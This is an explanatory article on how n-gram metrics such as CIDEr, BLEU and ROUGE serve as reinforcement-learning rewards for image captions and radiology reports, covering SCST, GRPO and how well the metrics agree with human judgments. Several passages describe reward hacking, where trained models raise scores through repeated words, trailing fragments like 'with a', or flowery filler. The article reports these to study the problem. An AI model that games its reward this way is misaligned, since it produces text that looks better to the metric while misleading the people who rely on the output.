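# CIDEr and other n-gram metrics as training rewards for long text, and the use of hybrid rewards

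## What does it mean to train a model on a text metric?

An image captioning model takes in a picture and writes a description of it word by word. Related models write radiology reports from X-rays. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have often trained such models in two stages. First, the model learns to imitate texts that people wrote. Then it writes its own texts, a formula scores each one, and training adjusts the model to make high-scoring texts more likely. This second stage is reinforcement learning, and the score is the reward. For captions, the formula has often been CIDEr, which scores a text by the word sequences it shares with human descriptions of the same picture.

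Training on text metrics began with one-sentence captions, spread to much longer texts, and is still in use. *DobicVLM* (2026), a system that writes chest X-ray reports, trains on a hybrid reward, which is a weighted sum of scores. It uses four rule-based scores. The largest weight, 0.35, goes to ROUGE-L, a word-overlap score from 2004, and the rest goes to checks on section headers, anatomical terms and length.

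### Counting shared words

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words: "red couch" is a 2-gram. A reference is a text, usually by a person, that serves as the standard of comparison for a generated one. An overlap metric computes a score from what the two have in common. Four of them recur in work on captions and reports:

- BLEU comes from machine translation and is based on the share of the generated text's n-grams, usually up to four words long, that also occur in a reference, with a penalty for texts that are too short.
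- ROUGE, which *ROUGE* (2004) introduced for summaries, mostly runs the other way and measures how much of the reference turns up in the generated text; its variant ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order.
- METEOR, which Banerjee and Lavie proposed in *METEOR* (2005), matches single words, gives credit for synonyms and shared stems, and takes points off when the matches lie scattered.
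- CIDEr is specific to captions and gives rare n-grams more weight than common ones; the version in practical use, CIDEr-D, also clips repeated n-grams and penalises differences in length.

Counting matching n-grams can treat a synonym and a wrong word alike. In a made-up example, the reference is "a red couch by the window" and the generated caption is "a red sofa by the window". Five of the caption's six words match, as do three of its five 2-grams, one of its four 3-grams and none of its three 4-grams. Those counts stay the same if "sofa" is changed to "dog". Only METEOR would count "sofa" as a match, because it has a list of synonyms.

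Extra references soften the problem because they supply more wordings to match. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2015) measured this effect in *Microsoft COCO Captions*. COCO is the standard collection of captioned photographs, with five human captions per picture. They collected one more human caption for each test picture and scored it as if a machine had written it. These captions earned a BLEU score (up to 4-grams) of 0.217 against five references, and 0.471 on the part of the test set that has forty references per picture. The score was higher because more of the wording matched a reference, not because the writing was better.

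### Imitation and its two faults

The first stage of training goes by the name of cross-entropy training. At each position the model receives the picture and the reference's words so far, and it assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary. The loss, which training tries to lower, adds up how badly the model did on the word that actually came next:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(w^*_t \mid w^*_1, \dots, w^*_{t-1})$$

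Here $w^*_t$ is the word at position $t$ in the reference, and $\theta$ is the model's parameters. A correct word adds 0.69 to the loss if the model gave it probability 0.5, and 4.6 if the model gave it probability 0.01.

In *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) made two criticisms of training a model to predict each next word of a reference text, and later work on captions adopted both. One is that the model never trains on its own output. The preceding words always come from a person during training but from the model in use, so one odd word can leave the model with a context that training didn't cover, which leads to further errors. They named this problem exposure bias. An earlier fix mixed some of the model's own words into the input but kept the reference's next word as the target, which can teach the model to make mistakes.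 In their example, if the reference is "I took a long walk" and the model has so far written "I took a walk", the target for the next position is "walk" again.

They also complain that the training loss is not the score people use to judge the model. Cross-entropy measures the prediction of one word at a time, while researchers compared systems by BLEU or ROUGE over whole texts, so training on the score itself seemed natural.

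### How a count can serve as a reward

Ordinary training can't optimize an overlap metric directly because it needs a slope, meaning how much the loss changes when a parameter changes slightly. An overlap metric has no useful slope. After a small parameter change, the model still produces the same words, so the score stays the same until a larger change replaces a word and makes the score jump.

Reinforcement learning gets around this by adjusting the model's probabilities and leaving the score alone. Suppose a model can write only two captions for a picture, one scoring 1.2 and the other 0.4, and produces the higher-scoring one with probability 0.3. Its average reward is 0.64. If that probability rises to 0.31, the average rises to 0.648. The average changes smoothly with the probability, and each caption's score stays fixed, so the scores don't need to be differentiated.

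A real model can write far more than two captions. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words there are 10^40 possible texts of ten words, so training cannot add them all up and works from samples instead. Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016), in *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*, used CIDEr as the reward and gave the gradient in this form:

$$\nabla_\theta L(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{w \sim p_\theta}\left[\, r(w)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(w) \,\right]$$

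The model writes a caption $w$, the metric gives it a score $r(w)$, and the update makes that caption more likely in proportion to the score. In practice, the update first subtracts a comparison score, so captions that score below it become less likely. Self-critical sequence training uses the score of the model's own most confident caption, and GRPO, the common method of 2026, uses the scores of other samples for the same picture. The large search space is also why the imitation stage comes first, since a model that started from random words would hardly ever write anything worth reinforcing.

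The derivation puts no condition on $r$, which can be CIDEr, a sum of seven metrics, or a score from another language model. This makes a hybrid reward easy to use. However, each sampled text receives only a single number, which doesn't show why the text received that score.

### The same score as a measure and as a target

CIDEr worked well as a measure. Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh (*CIDEr*, 2014) showed people a reference sentence and two candidates and asked which candidate was more similar to the reference. With 48 references per picture, CIDEr matched the majority choice in 84% of pairs on each of two test sets. In a separate run with 24 references, it matched 82% on both, while people predicting other people's choices scored 90% and 83%. Across five captioning systems, each system's win rate against the others under CIDEr correlated at 0.98 with its win rate in human judgments. Five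 systems is a small sample, but the high correlation makes sense because errors on single pairs mostly cancel over a hundred pictures.

All of that concerns texts that were not written to score well on CIDEr. The metric was new, so nobody could have trained the five systems to raise it. Training on a metric amounts to a search for texts that score high. If a metric scores one text in ten thousand far above what it deserves, it is still almost as good a measure. But a model in training writes a great many texts, and when it produces the overrated one, the update makes that text and others like it more likely. They then come up more often and are reinforced again. How a metric behaves as a reward therefore depends on the worst overestimate the search can reach, and the metric's average agreement with people is a poor guide to that.

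Economists call the general pattern Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart. It says that a statistic that tracks something well tends to stop tracking it once people use it as a target. In machine learning, the usual term is reward hacking, which means raising the reward without improving what it was meant to measure. The update rule above is enough to cause this, even without any intent to cheat.

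Vedantam and colleagues anticipated this problem. In a section on "gameability", they point out that the basic CIDEr score can rise when a long sentence repeats words that are likely to match, and they offer CIDEr-D as a defence. They also acknowledge that CIDEr has a narrower aim than measuring quality. It measures how closely a sentence resembles what most people write about the picture. The closest match is often not the sentence people like best, and that would remain true even if CIDEr measured resemblance perfectly.

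Rewards that use language models as judges can cause the same problem. In *BalCapRL*, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) trained captioning models at Apple with language models judging truth, completeness and style. One rule in their reward gives credit only for claims about things a person could point to in the picture. When they removed the rule, the model began to write polished filler. It described three stone blocks against a red background as a scene of balance and harmony, a reminder of nature's enduring beauty. This version scored lower than the starting model on all three of their benchmarks.

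### How long is long?

CIDEr was developed on short sentences. The two test sets behind the 84% figure average 8.8 and 10.59 words per sentence. COCO captions are about as long, partly because annotators were told to write at least eight words and leave out unimportant details.

Later work applied the same scores to texts several times that length. *CIDEr-R* (dos Santos, Colombini and Avila, 2021) worked on #PraCegoVer, a collection of Portuguese Instagram posts that describe their pictures for people who cannot see them, and compared its text lengths with COCO's. *Hybrid Reinforced Medical Report Generation with M-Linear Attention and Repetition Penalty* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2022) trained on two public collections of chest X-rays. The lengths it gives are limits on the model's output, set so that most reports fit. For detailed captions, *A Glance Is All You Need* (2026) measured a set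 of very thorough human descriptions, and *ZoomCap* (2026) compared four training sets of 450,000 pictures each.

| Texts | Length | Who wrote them |
|---|---|---|
| COCO captions | mean 10.5 words, standard deviation 2.2 | five paid workers per picture |
| #PraCegoVer descriptions | mean 37.8 words, standard deviation 26.8 | the person posting, once |
| Chest X-ray reports | limits of 114 and 184 tokens | a radiologist, once |
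| Detailed human descriptions (ImageInWords) | mean 171.2 words | human annotators |
| Detailed captions for training | means of 147.6, 193.5, 462.2 and 622.8 words | AI models |

After the first row of the table, the texts are fifteen to sixty times longer, and each has one reference wording instead of five. A metric that matches wording needs more references for longer texts, because they can be worded in more ways.

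### What a reader wants from a long text

A reader of an X-ray report cares about its accuracy (whether what it says is true), coverage (whether it says what matters) and fluency (whether it reads well), rather than its n-grams. These properties go by various names. *ITIScore* (2026) had people rate 20,400 long captions from ten models for fluency, relevance and completeness, which is nearly the same list. For short captions, it replaced completeness with conciseness, which suggests that coverage becomes a serious demand only when there is room for it.

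Accuracy and coverage can be measured by counting once a text is split into single claims. *CCCaption* (2026) defines correctness by how many of the caption's facts have a basis in the image, and completeness by how many of the image's facts the caption covers. If a caption makes 20 claims and 18 hold, its accuracy is 0.9; if it mentions 12 of 30 things worth mentioning, its coverage is 0.4. Errors are common even in checked output. In *A Glance Is All You Need*, captions from a pipeline with its own verification step averaged 29.3 claims, of which 7.0 were false. A model can become more accurate simply by saying less, so accuracy can rise while coverage falls. Fluency is harder to count, and recent systems mostly have a language model grade it.

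One generated report printed by Xu and colleagues fails on both accuracy and coverage. The radiologist had noted a borderline enlarged heart and nodular densities that fit a chronic disease. The model, trained on a weighted mix of seven overlap scores, wrote that the heart size was within normal limits and left out the nodular densities. Yet its text reads like a radiology report, and an overlap metric rewards it for three phrases that match the real report word for word: "acute cardiopulmonary disease", "no focal airspace" and "of the thoracic spine".

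Dos Santos and colleagues got a disfluent caption from a model trained to raise CIDEr-D. The picture is an aerial view of traffic at a bridge toll. In translation, the caption begins "aerial aerial aerial photo of the city of Florianópolis showing houses houses" and continues in the same way. A second model, trained on their modified score, wrote two short sentences with no repetition, but it placed the scene in Brasília, although the bridge is in Vitória.

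## How does CIDEr compute a score, and what does it miss?

CIDEr computes a score from the generated caption, the reference captions for the same picture, and a count of how common each n-gram is across the whole collection. It doesn't use the picture itself, so the caption's truth and coverage can affect the score only through wording shared with the references.

### From n-grams to a number

CIDEr first reduces each word to its stem, so "fishes", "fishing" and "fished" all become "fish". It then splits each text into n-grams of one to four words.

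Each n-gram receives a weight from a scheme called TF-IDF (term frequency times inverse document frequency), which comes from document search. For an n-gram $k$ in a text $s$, the weight is

$$g_k(s) = \frac{h_k(s)}{\sum_{l} h_l(s)} \, \log \frac{|I|}{d_k}$$

Here $h_k(s)$ is the number of times the n-gram occurs in the text, and the fraction is its share of all the n-grams there. $|I|$ is the number of images in the collection, and $d_k$ is the number of images for which at least one reference contains the n-gram. The logarithm weights each n-gram by its rarity, so the weight is zero for an n-gram that appears for every image and large for one that appears for only a few. Vedantam and colleagues reasoned that words people use for every picture carry little information about any one of them. When they gave all n-grams the same rarity weight, the score agreed with human judgments much less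 often.

The weights turn a text into a vector, which is a list of numbers with one entry per n-gram. CIDEr compares two texts by the cosine of the angle between their vectors. The cosine is 1 if the vectors have the same proportions and 0 if the texts share no n-gram that carries weight. For a caption $c$ and its references $s_1, \dots, s_m$, the score for n-grams of length $n$ is the average cosine:

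$$\text{CIDEr}_n(c, S) = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{g^n(c) \cdot g^n(s_j)}{\lVert g^n(c) \rVert \, \lVert g^n(s_j) \rVert}$$

The division by both vector lengths means that a word costs something if only one of the two texts has it, whether the caption added it or left it out. The final score gives the four n-gram lengths equal weight:

$$\text{CIDEr}(c, S) = \frac{1}{4} \sum_{n=1}^{4} \text{CIDEr}_n(c, S)$$

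CIDEr averages a caption's match over all the references, whereas METEOR and ROUGE-L keep only the best match. Captions therefore score higher when they use wording that many references share. If half the references use "couch" and half use "sofa", a caption with either word scores lower against the other half. Vedantam and colleagues also tried keeping only the best match, which did slightly worse.

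Since $d_k$ counts images across the collection, a caption's score also depends on the references for other images, as *Is my automatic audio captioning system so bad?* (2022) points out. The same caption with the same references can get a different score in another dataset.

### A false caption at 0.78 and a true one at 0.01

Suppose a collection has 1,000 images, and we count how many have each of these words in their references. The counts are invented, and the weights are natural logarithms.

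| | a | on | red | dog | cat | lies | couch | rests | sofa | puppy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 1000 | 500 | 100 | 50 | 40 | 25 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Weight | 0 | 0.69 | 2.30 | 3.00 | 3.22 | 3.69 | 3.91 | 4.61 | 4.61 | 5.30 |

This example uses single words only and has one reference, "a dog lies on a red couch". The share-of-text fractions cancel in the cosine, so the weights in the table are enough. The reference's vector has entries for "dog", "lies", "on", "red" and "couch", and its length (the square root of the sum of the squared entries) is 6.61.

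The false caption "a cat lies on a red couch" has "cat" in place of "dog", and its vector has length 6.71. The squared weights of the four shared words add up to about 34.7, which gives

$$\frac{34.7}{6.61 \times 6.71} \approx 0.78$$

The accurate caption "a puppy rests on a sofa" shares only two words with the reference: "a", which has zero weight, and "on", which has little. It scores 0.48 / (6.61 × 8.42), or about 0.01.

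"A dog lies on a red sofa" scores 0.61, so a harmless synonym lowers the score more than the wrong animal does. In this collection "couch" is rarer than "dog", so omitting it lowers the score more, and "sofa" is rarer than "cat", so it adds more unmatched weight. CIDEr uses rarity as a proxy for importance, but a rare word can be unimportant. *Re-evaluating Automatic Metrics for Image Captioning* (2016) made the same criticism, that CIDEr's weights sometimes favour unimportant details.

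Longer n-grams widen the gap between the two captions. The caption with the cat shares four of its six 2-grams with the reference, three of its five 3-grams and two of its four 4-grams. The caption with the puppy shares one 2-gram, "on a", and no 3-grams or 4-grams.

Real captions show the same problem. *SPICE* (Anderson, Fernando and colleagues, 2016) gives two COCO captions that people wrote for the same picture, "A shiny metal pot filled with some diced veggies" and "The pan on the stove has chopped vegetables in it". They share no words, so each would score zero against the other under any choice of weights. The paper also gives the opposite case, in which two captions share the phrase "standing on top of a" but one describes a girl on a tennis court and the other a giraffe in a field. CIDEr should help somewhat with this case, because it gives less weight to stock phrases that appear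 in captions for many pictures.

### What CIDEr-D changes

A model can also raise its basic score by repeating the words it is most confident in. Suppose it is confident that an animal is lying on a red couch but unsure which animal it is. If it writes "a cat lies lies on a red red couch couch", the repeated words outweigh the doubtful "cat", and the single-word score rises from 0.78 to 0.86.

Vedantam and colleagues had this kind of gaming in mind when they proposed CIDEr-D. It makes three changes:

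- It drops stemming, so a caption has to use the right form of each word.
- It multiplies each comparison by a penalty for the difference in length, to discourage long sentences that repeat likely words. The penalty follows a Gaussian (bell-shaped) curve with a width, sigma, of 6 words. A caption one word too long or too short keeps 99% of its score, one that is six words off keeps 61%, and one that is twelve words off keeps 14%.
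- It clips counts, so that an n-gram earns credit only as many times as the reference contains it. Without clipping, a model could repeat safe words until the caption reached the right length, and the length penalty would not catch it.

The formula for each n-gram length becomes

$$\text{CIDEr-D}_n(c, S) = \frac{10}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} e^{-\frac{(l(c) - l(s_j))^2}{2\sigma^2}} \; \frac{\min\left(g^n(c),\, g^n(s_j)\right) \cdot g^n(s_j)}{\lVert g^n(c) \rVert \, \lVert g^n(s_j) \rVert}$$

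where $l$ is the length of a text in words and the minimum applies to each entry separately. The factor of 10 only brings the numbers closer to those of other metrics. As before, the final score is the average over the four n-gram lengths.

In the example, clipping the counts cuts the stuttering caption's score from 0.86 to 0.43, and the penalty for its three extra words lowers it to 0.38 (before the factor of 10). The false caption "a cat lies on a red couch" keeps its 0.78 because it repeats nothing too often and has exactly the right length. All three changes concern the form of the text, and none of them adds a penalty for false statements.

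CIDEr and CIDEr-D mostly agree on ordinary sentences, with a rank correlation of 0.94. Chen and colleagues adopted CIDEr-D for the COCO caption evaluation server. Its length penalty depends only on the difference in word count between the caption and the reference, which suits references of about ten words. Dos Santos and colleagues later proposed a variant, CIDEr-R, for longer references.

CIDEr scores can go up to 10, which a caption would reach by being identical to every reference. The additional human captions that Chen and colleagues collected scored only 0.854 against five references and 0.910 against forty, because even careful writers describe the same picture in very different words.

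### How well did CIDEr match human judgments?

Vedantam and colleagues built two test collections with 50 sentences per picture: PASCAL-50S, with 1,000 photographs, and ABSTRACT-50S, with 500 clip-art scenes. An early trial on 50 pictures had shown that the metrics became more accurate with more reference sentences, and that the improvement levelled off at around 50.

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw a reference sentence, A, and two candidate captions, B and C, without the picture, and picked the candidate more similar to A. The instructions did not mention that the sentences described pictures, though some workers commented that they had imagined the scene. Three workers judged each triplet, and the researchers repeated the comparison with up to 48 references as sentence A. The candidate that won most of these triplets counted as the human choice, and a metric was right if it gave that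 candidate the higher score.

CIDEr's overall accuracy of 84% averages over pairs of very different difficulty. The table gives the accuracy in percent for each kind of pair:

| Kind of pair | CIDEr | METEOR | ROUGE | BLEU (up to 4-grams) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photos: two machine captions | 72.2 | 67.7 | 64.4 | 63.6 |
| Photos: two human captions | 71.8 | 65.2 | 66.3 | 64.8 |
| Photos: human and machine | 92.1 | 96.4 | 95.8 | 93.8 |
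| Photos: one from another picture | 99.7 | 99.3 | 98.5 | 97.7 |
| Clip art: two human captions | 71.5 | 69.5 | 71.5 | 65.5 |
| Clip art: one from another picture | 96.0 | 94.0 | 91.0 | 93.0 |

Every metric does well when one caption belongs to a different picture, and such pairs make up a quarter of the photograph test and half of the clip-art test. The pairs of machine captions matter most for a reward, because reinforcement learning compares captions that a model wrote for the same picture. CIDEr ranked 72.2% of those pairs correctly, which was clearly better than the other three metrics. Guessing would get 50%. Ranking captions during training is probably harder, since two samples from one model tend to differ less than captions from two of the five quite different systems in this test.

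These results also depend on far more references than the five per picture that COCO mostly provides. With five references on PASCAL-50S, Anderson and colleagues measured 78.9% for CIDEr overall and 64.6% on pairs of machine captions. Berger, Stanovsky and colleagues (2024) repeated the test in *Surveying the Landscape of Image Captioning Evaluation* and got 79.8% and 64.9%. METEOR scored slightly higher overall both times, at 80.8% and 80.4%. Vedantam and colleagues had already found that METEOR did best on the photographs with five references. They attributed this to its softer matching, which helps when there are few wordings to match.

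### Human-like captions and captions that people like

Vedantam and colleagues designed the triplet test to measure how human-like a caption is, rather than how much people like it. Judges compare captions by their similarity to a given sentence, which is easier and more objective than deciding which caption is better, because that would require weighing grammar, accuracy and importance against each other.

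They also showed new workers the picture with two candidate captions and asked which described it better, collecting 11 judgments per pair. These workers often didn't choose the caption that had won on similarity, and they often favoured longer sentences. An appendix compares METEOR's 79.5% accuracy at predicting the better caption, using five references, with CIDEr's 84% accuracy at predicting the more similar one, using 48. The two figures measure different things, so the comparison can't show that CIDEr is better at finding the caption people like.

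The same appendix illustrates the preference for typical sentences. The researchers took 48 human sentences about one photograph and scored each against the other 47, using single words. "A man is fishing in a canoe on a lake" scored highest. "A lone fisherman sits in a canoe with a pole in the water" came 46th, just ahead of the garbled "A man is rowing a man in a river". The lone fisherman sentence is clear and specific, but few other people chose those words.

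Captioning systems can also rank differently on similarity and on quality. In the 2015 COCO Captioning Challenge, people judged captions from 15 systems and from humans. Anderson and colleagues compared these judgments with metric scores on 1,000 pictures with forty references each. CIDEr's correlation with the share of captions that people found at least as good as a human's was only 0.43, which was not statistically significant. Vedantam and colleagues had found a correlation of 0.98 for five older systems, but their judges had compared sentences for similarity. Much of the weak correlation is probably due to the human captions, which people ranked first but which ranked seventh on CIDEr.

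CIDEr did much better on correctness, where its correlation with people's ratings was 0.81. Its correlation with their ratings of detail was −0.21, too weak to distinguish from zero. A system in this competition could therefore raise its CIDEr score without describing more of the picture, which suggests that CIDEr may be a poor measure for longer texts, where readers want coverage.

### True captions in other words

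Anderson and colleagues proposed their own metric, SPICE, which parses the caption and the references into small statements about objects, attributes and relations, such as "there is a girl", "she is young" and "she is standing". Its score combines the share of the caption's statements that appear in the references with the share of the references' statements that appear in the caption. SPICE counts synonyms as matches and does not assess grammar. In the COCO challenge, its correlation with the same overall human judgment was 0.88.

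dos Santos and colleagues put the two approaches against each other in a small test. They wrote 15 triplets for three pictures, each with a reference, a correct caption and an incorrect one. CIDEr-D gave the correct caption the higher score once, and SPICE did so 11 times. METEOR managed four, ROUGE-L one and BLEU none.

CIDEr-D can score an incorrect caption above correct ones. For one picture, the reference is "A young girl is preparing to blow out her candle". A caption that replaces the girl with a dog scores 5.37 out of 10, while a correct caption with "is about to" instead of "is preparing to" scores 4.52. Another correct caption, which calls the girl a kid and describes the dessert, scores only 0.61. SPICE did penalize the wrong subject, giving the dog caption 20 out of 100 and the "about to" caption 80.

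Another picture shows a bird on a cow's back, with a dog nearby. The incorrect caption, a string of fragments that begins "A bird sitting on the on on on", scored 2.01 under CIDEr-D, while "A cow standing next to a dog on dirt ground" scored 0.15. Clipping removes credit for extra copies of a word, but not for the matching phrases between them. SPICE, which doesn't check grammar, also got some of the triplets with repeated words wrong.

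Dos Santos and colleagues built the triplets to expose weaknesses, and most of them pair an accurate but reworded caption with a false one that copies much of the reference. The result of one out of 15 therefore doesn't estimate how often CIDEr-D fails on ordinary captions. It does show that the failure in the worked example also occurs with real word frequencies and n-grams of all four lengths.

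Berger and colleagues ran a much larger test of a related ability. They paired machine captions with versions corrected by people, leaving out captions that needed no change, which gave them 4,344 pairs. CIDEr gave the corrected version the higher score in 54.3% of pairs, barely better than chance. SPICE reached 67.6% and METEOR 66.3%. CLIPScore, which uses a neural network to compare the caption with the image and needs no references, reached 80.8%. The test assumes that every correction improved the caption, which may not always be true, but this affects all the metrics alike. A correction often changes only a few words, and CIDEr's score rises only if the new words match the references better than the old ones did.

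By 2026 CIDEr was far behind the best metrics at matching human ratings. *Do learned image captioning metrics generalize?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared 33 metrics on several sets of these ratings. On Flickr8k-Expert, where three experts rated each caption against its picture, CIDEr came 29th, and the rest of the bottom six were SPICE, METEOR, ROUGE-L and two versions of BLEU. CIDEr's rank correlation with the ratings was 0.44, the same as Anderson and colleagues had found ten years earlier. They had put the agreement between the human raters at 0.73. The highest correlation in the 2026 comparison was 0.60, for Rigel, a model trained on human ratings to judge captions. Yet the paper that introduced it, *Rigel* (2026), still describes the overlap metrics as standard in the literature.

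Zhang and colleagues also read the cases where metrics and people disagreed most. Overlap metrics gave low scores to correct captions worded differently from the references, and sometimes to captions with a misspelt word. In one case, every metric except CIDEr ranked a correct, specific caption first.

Newer metrics also have trouble with false details. For example, the metrics based on learned similarity ranked a caption near the top even though it mentioned two women and the picture showed a woman and a man. A model given the picture and the references together ranked the caption low, as people did, but such models made the same kind of mistake in other cases.

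## How does self-critical training raise CIDEr, and what habits does it teach?

Rennie and colleagues at IBM developed self-critical sequence training (SCST), which made CIDEr a standard reward for captioning models. Their addition to the update described earlier was a comparison score for each sample that takes little compute to obtain.

### The update, step by step

SCST tries to raise the average CIDEr-D score over all the captions a model could write for a picture. Written as a loss, which training lowers, this is

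$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{w} p_\theta(w)\, r(w)$$

where $p_\theta(w)$ is the probability that the model writes caption $w$ and $r(w)$ is the caption's score. Only the probabilities depend on the parameters, so the gradient is $-\sum_w r(w)\, \nabla_\theta p_\theta(w)$. That sum runs over far too many captions to compute. The way out is the identity $\nabla p = p\, \nabla \log p$, which puts the probability back into each term and turns the sum into an average over captions that the model itself writes:

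$$\nabla_\theta L(\theta) = -\sum_{w} p_\theta(w)\, r(w)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(w) = -\mathbb{E}_{w \sim p_\theta}\left[\, r(w)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(w) \,\right]$$

Ronald Williams published this method in 1992 as REINFORCE. An average can be estimated from samples, and in practice the estimate uses a single sampled caption per picture.

One sample gives a noisy estimate. CIDEr is never negative, so every caption the model happens to sample becomes more likely, including bad ones, and only over many samples do the good ones win out. Subtracting a fixed number $b$, called a baseline, from every score reduces the noise. It doesn't bias the result, because the part of the gradient that contains $b$ averages to zero:

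$$\mathbb{E}_{w \sim p_\theta}\left[\, b\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(w) \,\right] = b \sum_{w} \nabla_\theta p_\theta(w) = b\, \nabla_\theta \sum_{w} p_\theta(w) = b\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

The probabilities always add up to 1, so the slope of their sum is zero. The proof requires only that $b$ doesn't depend on which caption the model sampled.

The earlier model with two possible captions shows the effect. The better caption scores 1.2 and has probability 0.3, and the other scores 0.4 and has probability 0.7. Let the parameter be the raw score that the model gives the better caption before converting it into a probability. The slope of the log-probability with respect to this parameter is 0.7 for the better caption and −0.3 for the other. The table shows how far each sample pushes the parameter.

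| | Better caption sampled (30%) | Other caption sampled (70%) | Average push |
|---|---|---|---|
| No baseline | 1.2 × 0.7 = 0.84 | 0.4 × (−0.3) = −0.12 | 0.168 |
| Baseline of 0.4 | 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 | 0 × (−0.3) = 0 | 0.168 |

The average is the same in both rows, but the baseline cuts the variance by about two thirds.

A good baseline is close to the expected score for that picture. Earlier methods trained an extra component to predict it. Rennie and colleagues instead generated a second caption greedily, taking the most probable word at every position, and used its score as the baseline. The model would also produce this greedy caption in use, so a sampled caption gains probability only if it scores higher than the model's current output.

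### One update

Suppose the greedy caption scores 1.00 and the sampled caption 1.20. The difference, 0.20, is the sample's advantage. At each position $t$ the model has a raw score for every word in its vocabulary, and the gradient for a word $v$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_t(v)} = \left( r(w^s) - r(\hat{w}) \right) \left( p_\theta(v) - \mathbf{1}[v = w^s_t] \right)$$

where $w^s$ is the sample, $\hat{w}$ is the greedy caption, and the last term is 1 for the sampled word and 0 for all others. If the sampled word had probability 0.10, its gradient is 0.20 × (0.10 − 1) = −0.18. A rival word with probability 0.60 gets 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.12. Training moves against the gradient, so the sampled word's raw score goes up and the rival's goes down. With a sample that scored 0.90, the advantage would be −0.10 and both would move the other way, half as far. A sample identical to the greedy caption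 changes nothing.

Every word of the sample gets the same weight of 0.20, whether or not it raised the score. In the invented collection from the previous section, the reference is "a dog lies on a red couch". A greedy caption of "a dog lies on a sofa" scores 0.52 on single words, while the sample "a cat lies on a red couch" scores 0.78. The update then makes "cat" more likely along with "red" and "couch", even though the greedy caption had the right animal.

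Other samples may correct this, since "a dog lies on a red couch" would score even higher. Rennie and colleagues also tried giving each word its own baseline, by keeping the sample up to that word and letting the model finish the caption greedily. This brought no significant further gain on COCO.

### Comparing captions within a group

SCST depends on one greedy caption, and if that caption happens to be poor, even a mediocre sample looks good. GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, drops the greedy caption. Researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced it in 2024 for mathematical reasoning. The model samples several texts for the same input, and each text's advantage is its distance from the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation:

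$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

If five captions score 1.20, 1.10, 1.00, 0.90 and 0.80, their mean is 1.00 and their standard deviation is 0.14, so the advantages are 1.41, 0.71, 0, −0.71 and −1.41. If the scores were ten times closer together, from 1.02 down to 0.98, the advantages would be the same. A tiny difference in CIDEr can therefore affect the model's training as much as a large one, which is a drawback when the metric can't reliably rank similar captions.

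GRPO also discourages large changes to the model in two ways that SCST does not. It stops rewarding a change once a text's probability has moved more than a set fraction from its value when the text was sampled. It also adds a penalty that grows as the model moves away from a fixed earlier model, called the reference model.

Liang (2025), in *Group Relative Policy Optimization for Image Captioning*, used GRPO to train a small captioning model with a single decoder layer, with CIDEr as the reward and five samples per picture. On COCO, CIDEr was 84.3 after cross-entropy training, 97.6 after SCST and 100.0 after GRPO. (Papers usually multiply CIDEr-D scores by 100, so 100.0 means 1.0 on the scale that runs to 10.) On Flickr8k, which has only 8,000 pictures, the corresponding scores were 34.2, 36.6 and 38.3. Validation scores on Flickr8k occasionally dropped suddenly and steeply under SCST, while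 GRPO stayed stable.

GRPO needed 5 passes through the training data and SCST had 20, but GRPO scored five samples per picture on each pass, so the total number of scored samples was similar. The comparison supports GRPO as a steadier way to raise CIDEr, but it includes no human ratings, and GRPO uses the same reward as SCST.

### How far the scores rose

Rennie and colleagues trained a simple captioning network with cross-entropy and then with SCST. SCST raised its CIDEr score on the usual COCO test split of 5,000 images from 90.9 to 106.3, a large gain at the time. The earlier method of Ranzato and colleagues brought the same network to 104.9 with a learned baseline and 101.9 with no baseline. Most of the gain therefore came from training on CIDEr, and the greedy baseline added a little more.

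On the official COCO server, whose test references are secret, the best score as of April 2017 also happened to be 104.9. A combination of four SCST-trained models raised it to 114.7. Each model used attention, which let it draw on different parts of the picture for each word.

They also trained the simple network on each of the other metrics in turn. The rows show what they trained on, and the columns show the resulting scores:

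| Trained on | CIDEr | METEOR | ROUGE-L | BLEU (up to 4-grams) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only | 90.9 | 24.1 | 52.3 | 28.6 |
| CIDEr | **106.3** | 25.5 | 54.3 | 31.9 |
| METEOR | 80.5 | **25.9** | 51.3 | 25.3 |
| ROUGE-L | 97.7 | 24.5 | **55.4** | 31.6 |
| BLEU | 94.4 | 24.6 | 53.9 | **33.2** |

Each of the four metrics reached its highest value when it was the reward. Training on METEOR raised METEOR by 1.8 points but lowered the other three, with CIDEr falling to 80.5. The choice of reward can therefore matter a great deal, which suggests that the four metrics do not measure one underlying quality.

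In this table, training on CIDEr also raised every other metric, by at least about two thirds of the gain that metric showed when it was itself the reward. Rennie and colleagues tried mixing several metrics but found nothing better overall than CIDEr alone, so they used it.

They also judged that SCST made attention models' captions more accurate and more descriptive for pictures of objects in unusual places. One test picture shows a boat among buildings. Attention models trained with cross-entropy gave it the ungrammatical caption "a blue of a building with a blue umbrella on it". After SCST, the same kind of model wrote "a blue boat is sitting on the side of a building".

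This evidence is weaker than the scores because it comes from reading examples, without ratings from independent judges. "Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning" reports that the captions from all its systems were about equally good on ordinary COCO pictures, where CIDEr had risen so much. The models without attention got the boat picture wrong both before and after SCST. The other three metrics provide only weak support for CIDEr, because they also compare the caption's words with the same references.

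SPICE is a somewhat different check. In Liang's COCO experiment, SCST raised CIDEr by 13.3 points but left SPICE unchanged at 16.4, while GRPO raised SPICE to 17.1.

### Captions that end in "with a"

Rennie and colleagues found the first bad habit while developing SCST. A captioning model ends a sentence by producing a special end marker. When the researchers left this marker out of the text that CIDEr scored, most of the gains came from fragments such as "with a" and "and a", despite CIDEr-D's clipping and length penalty.

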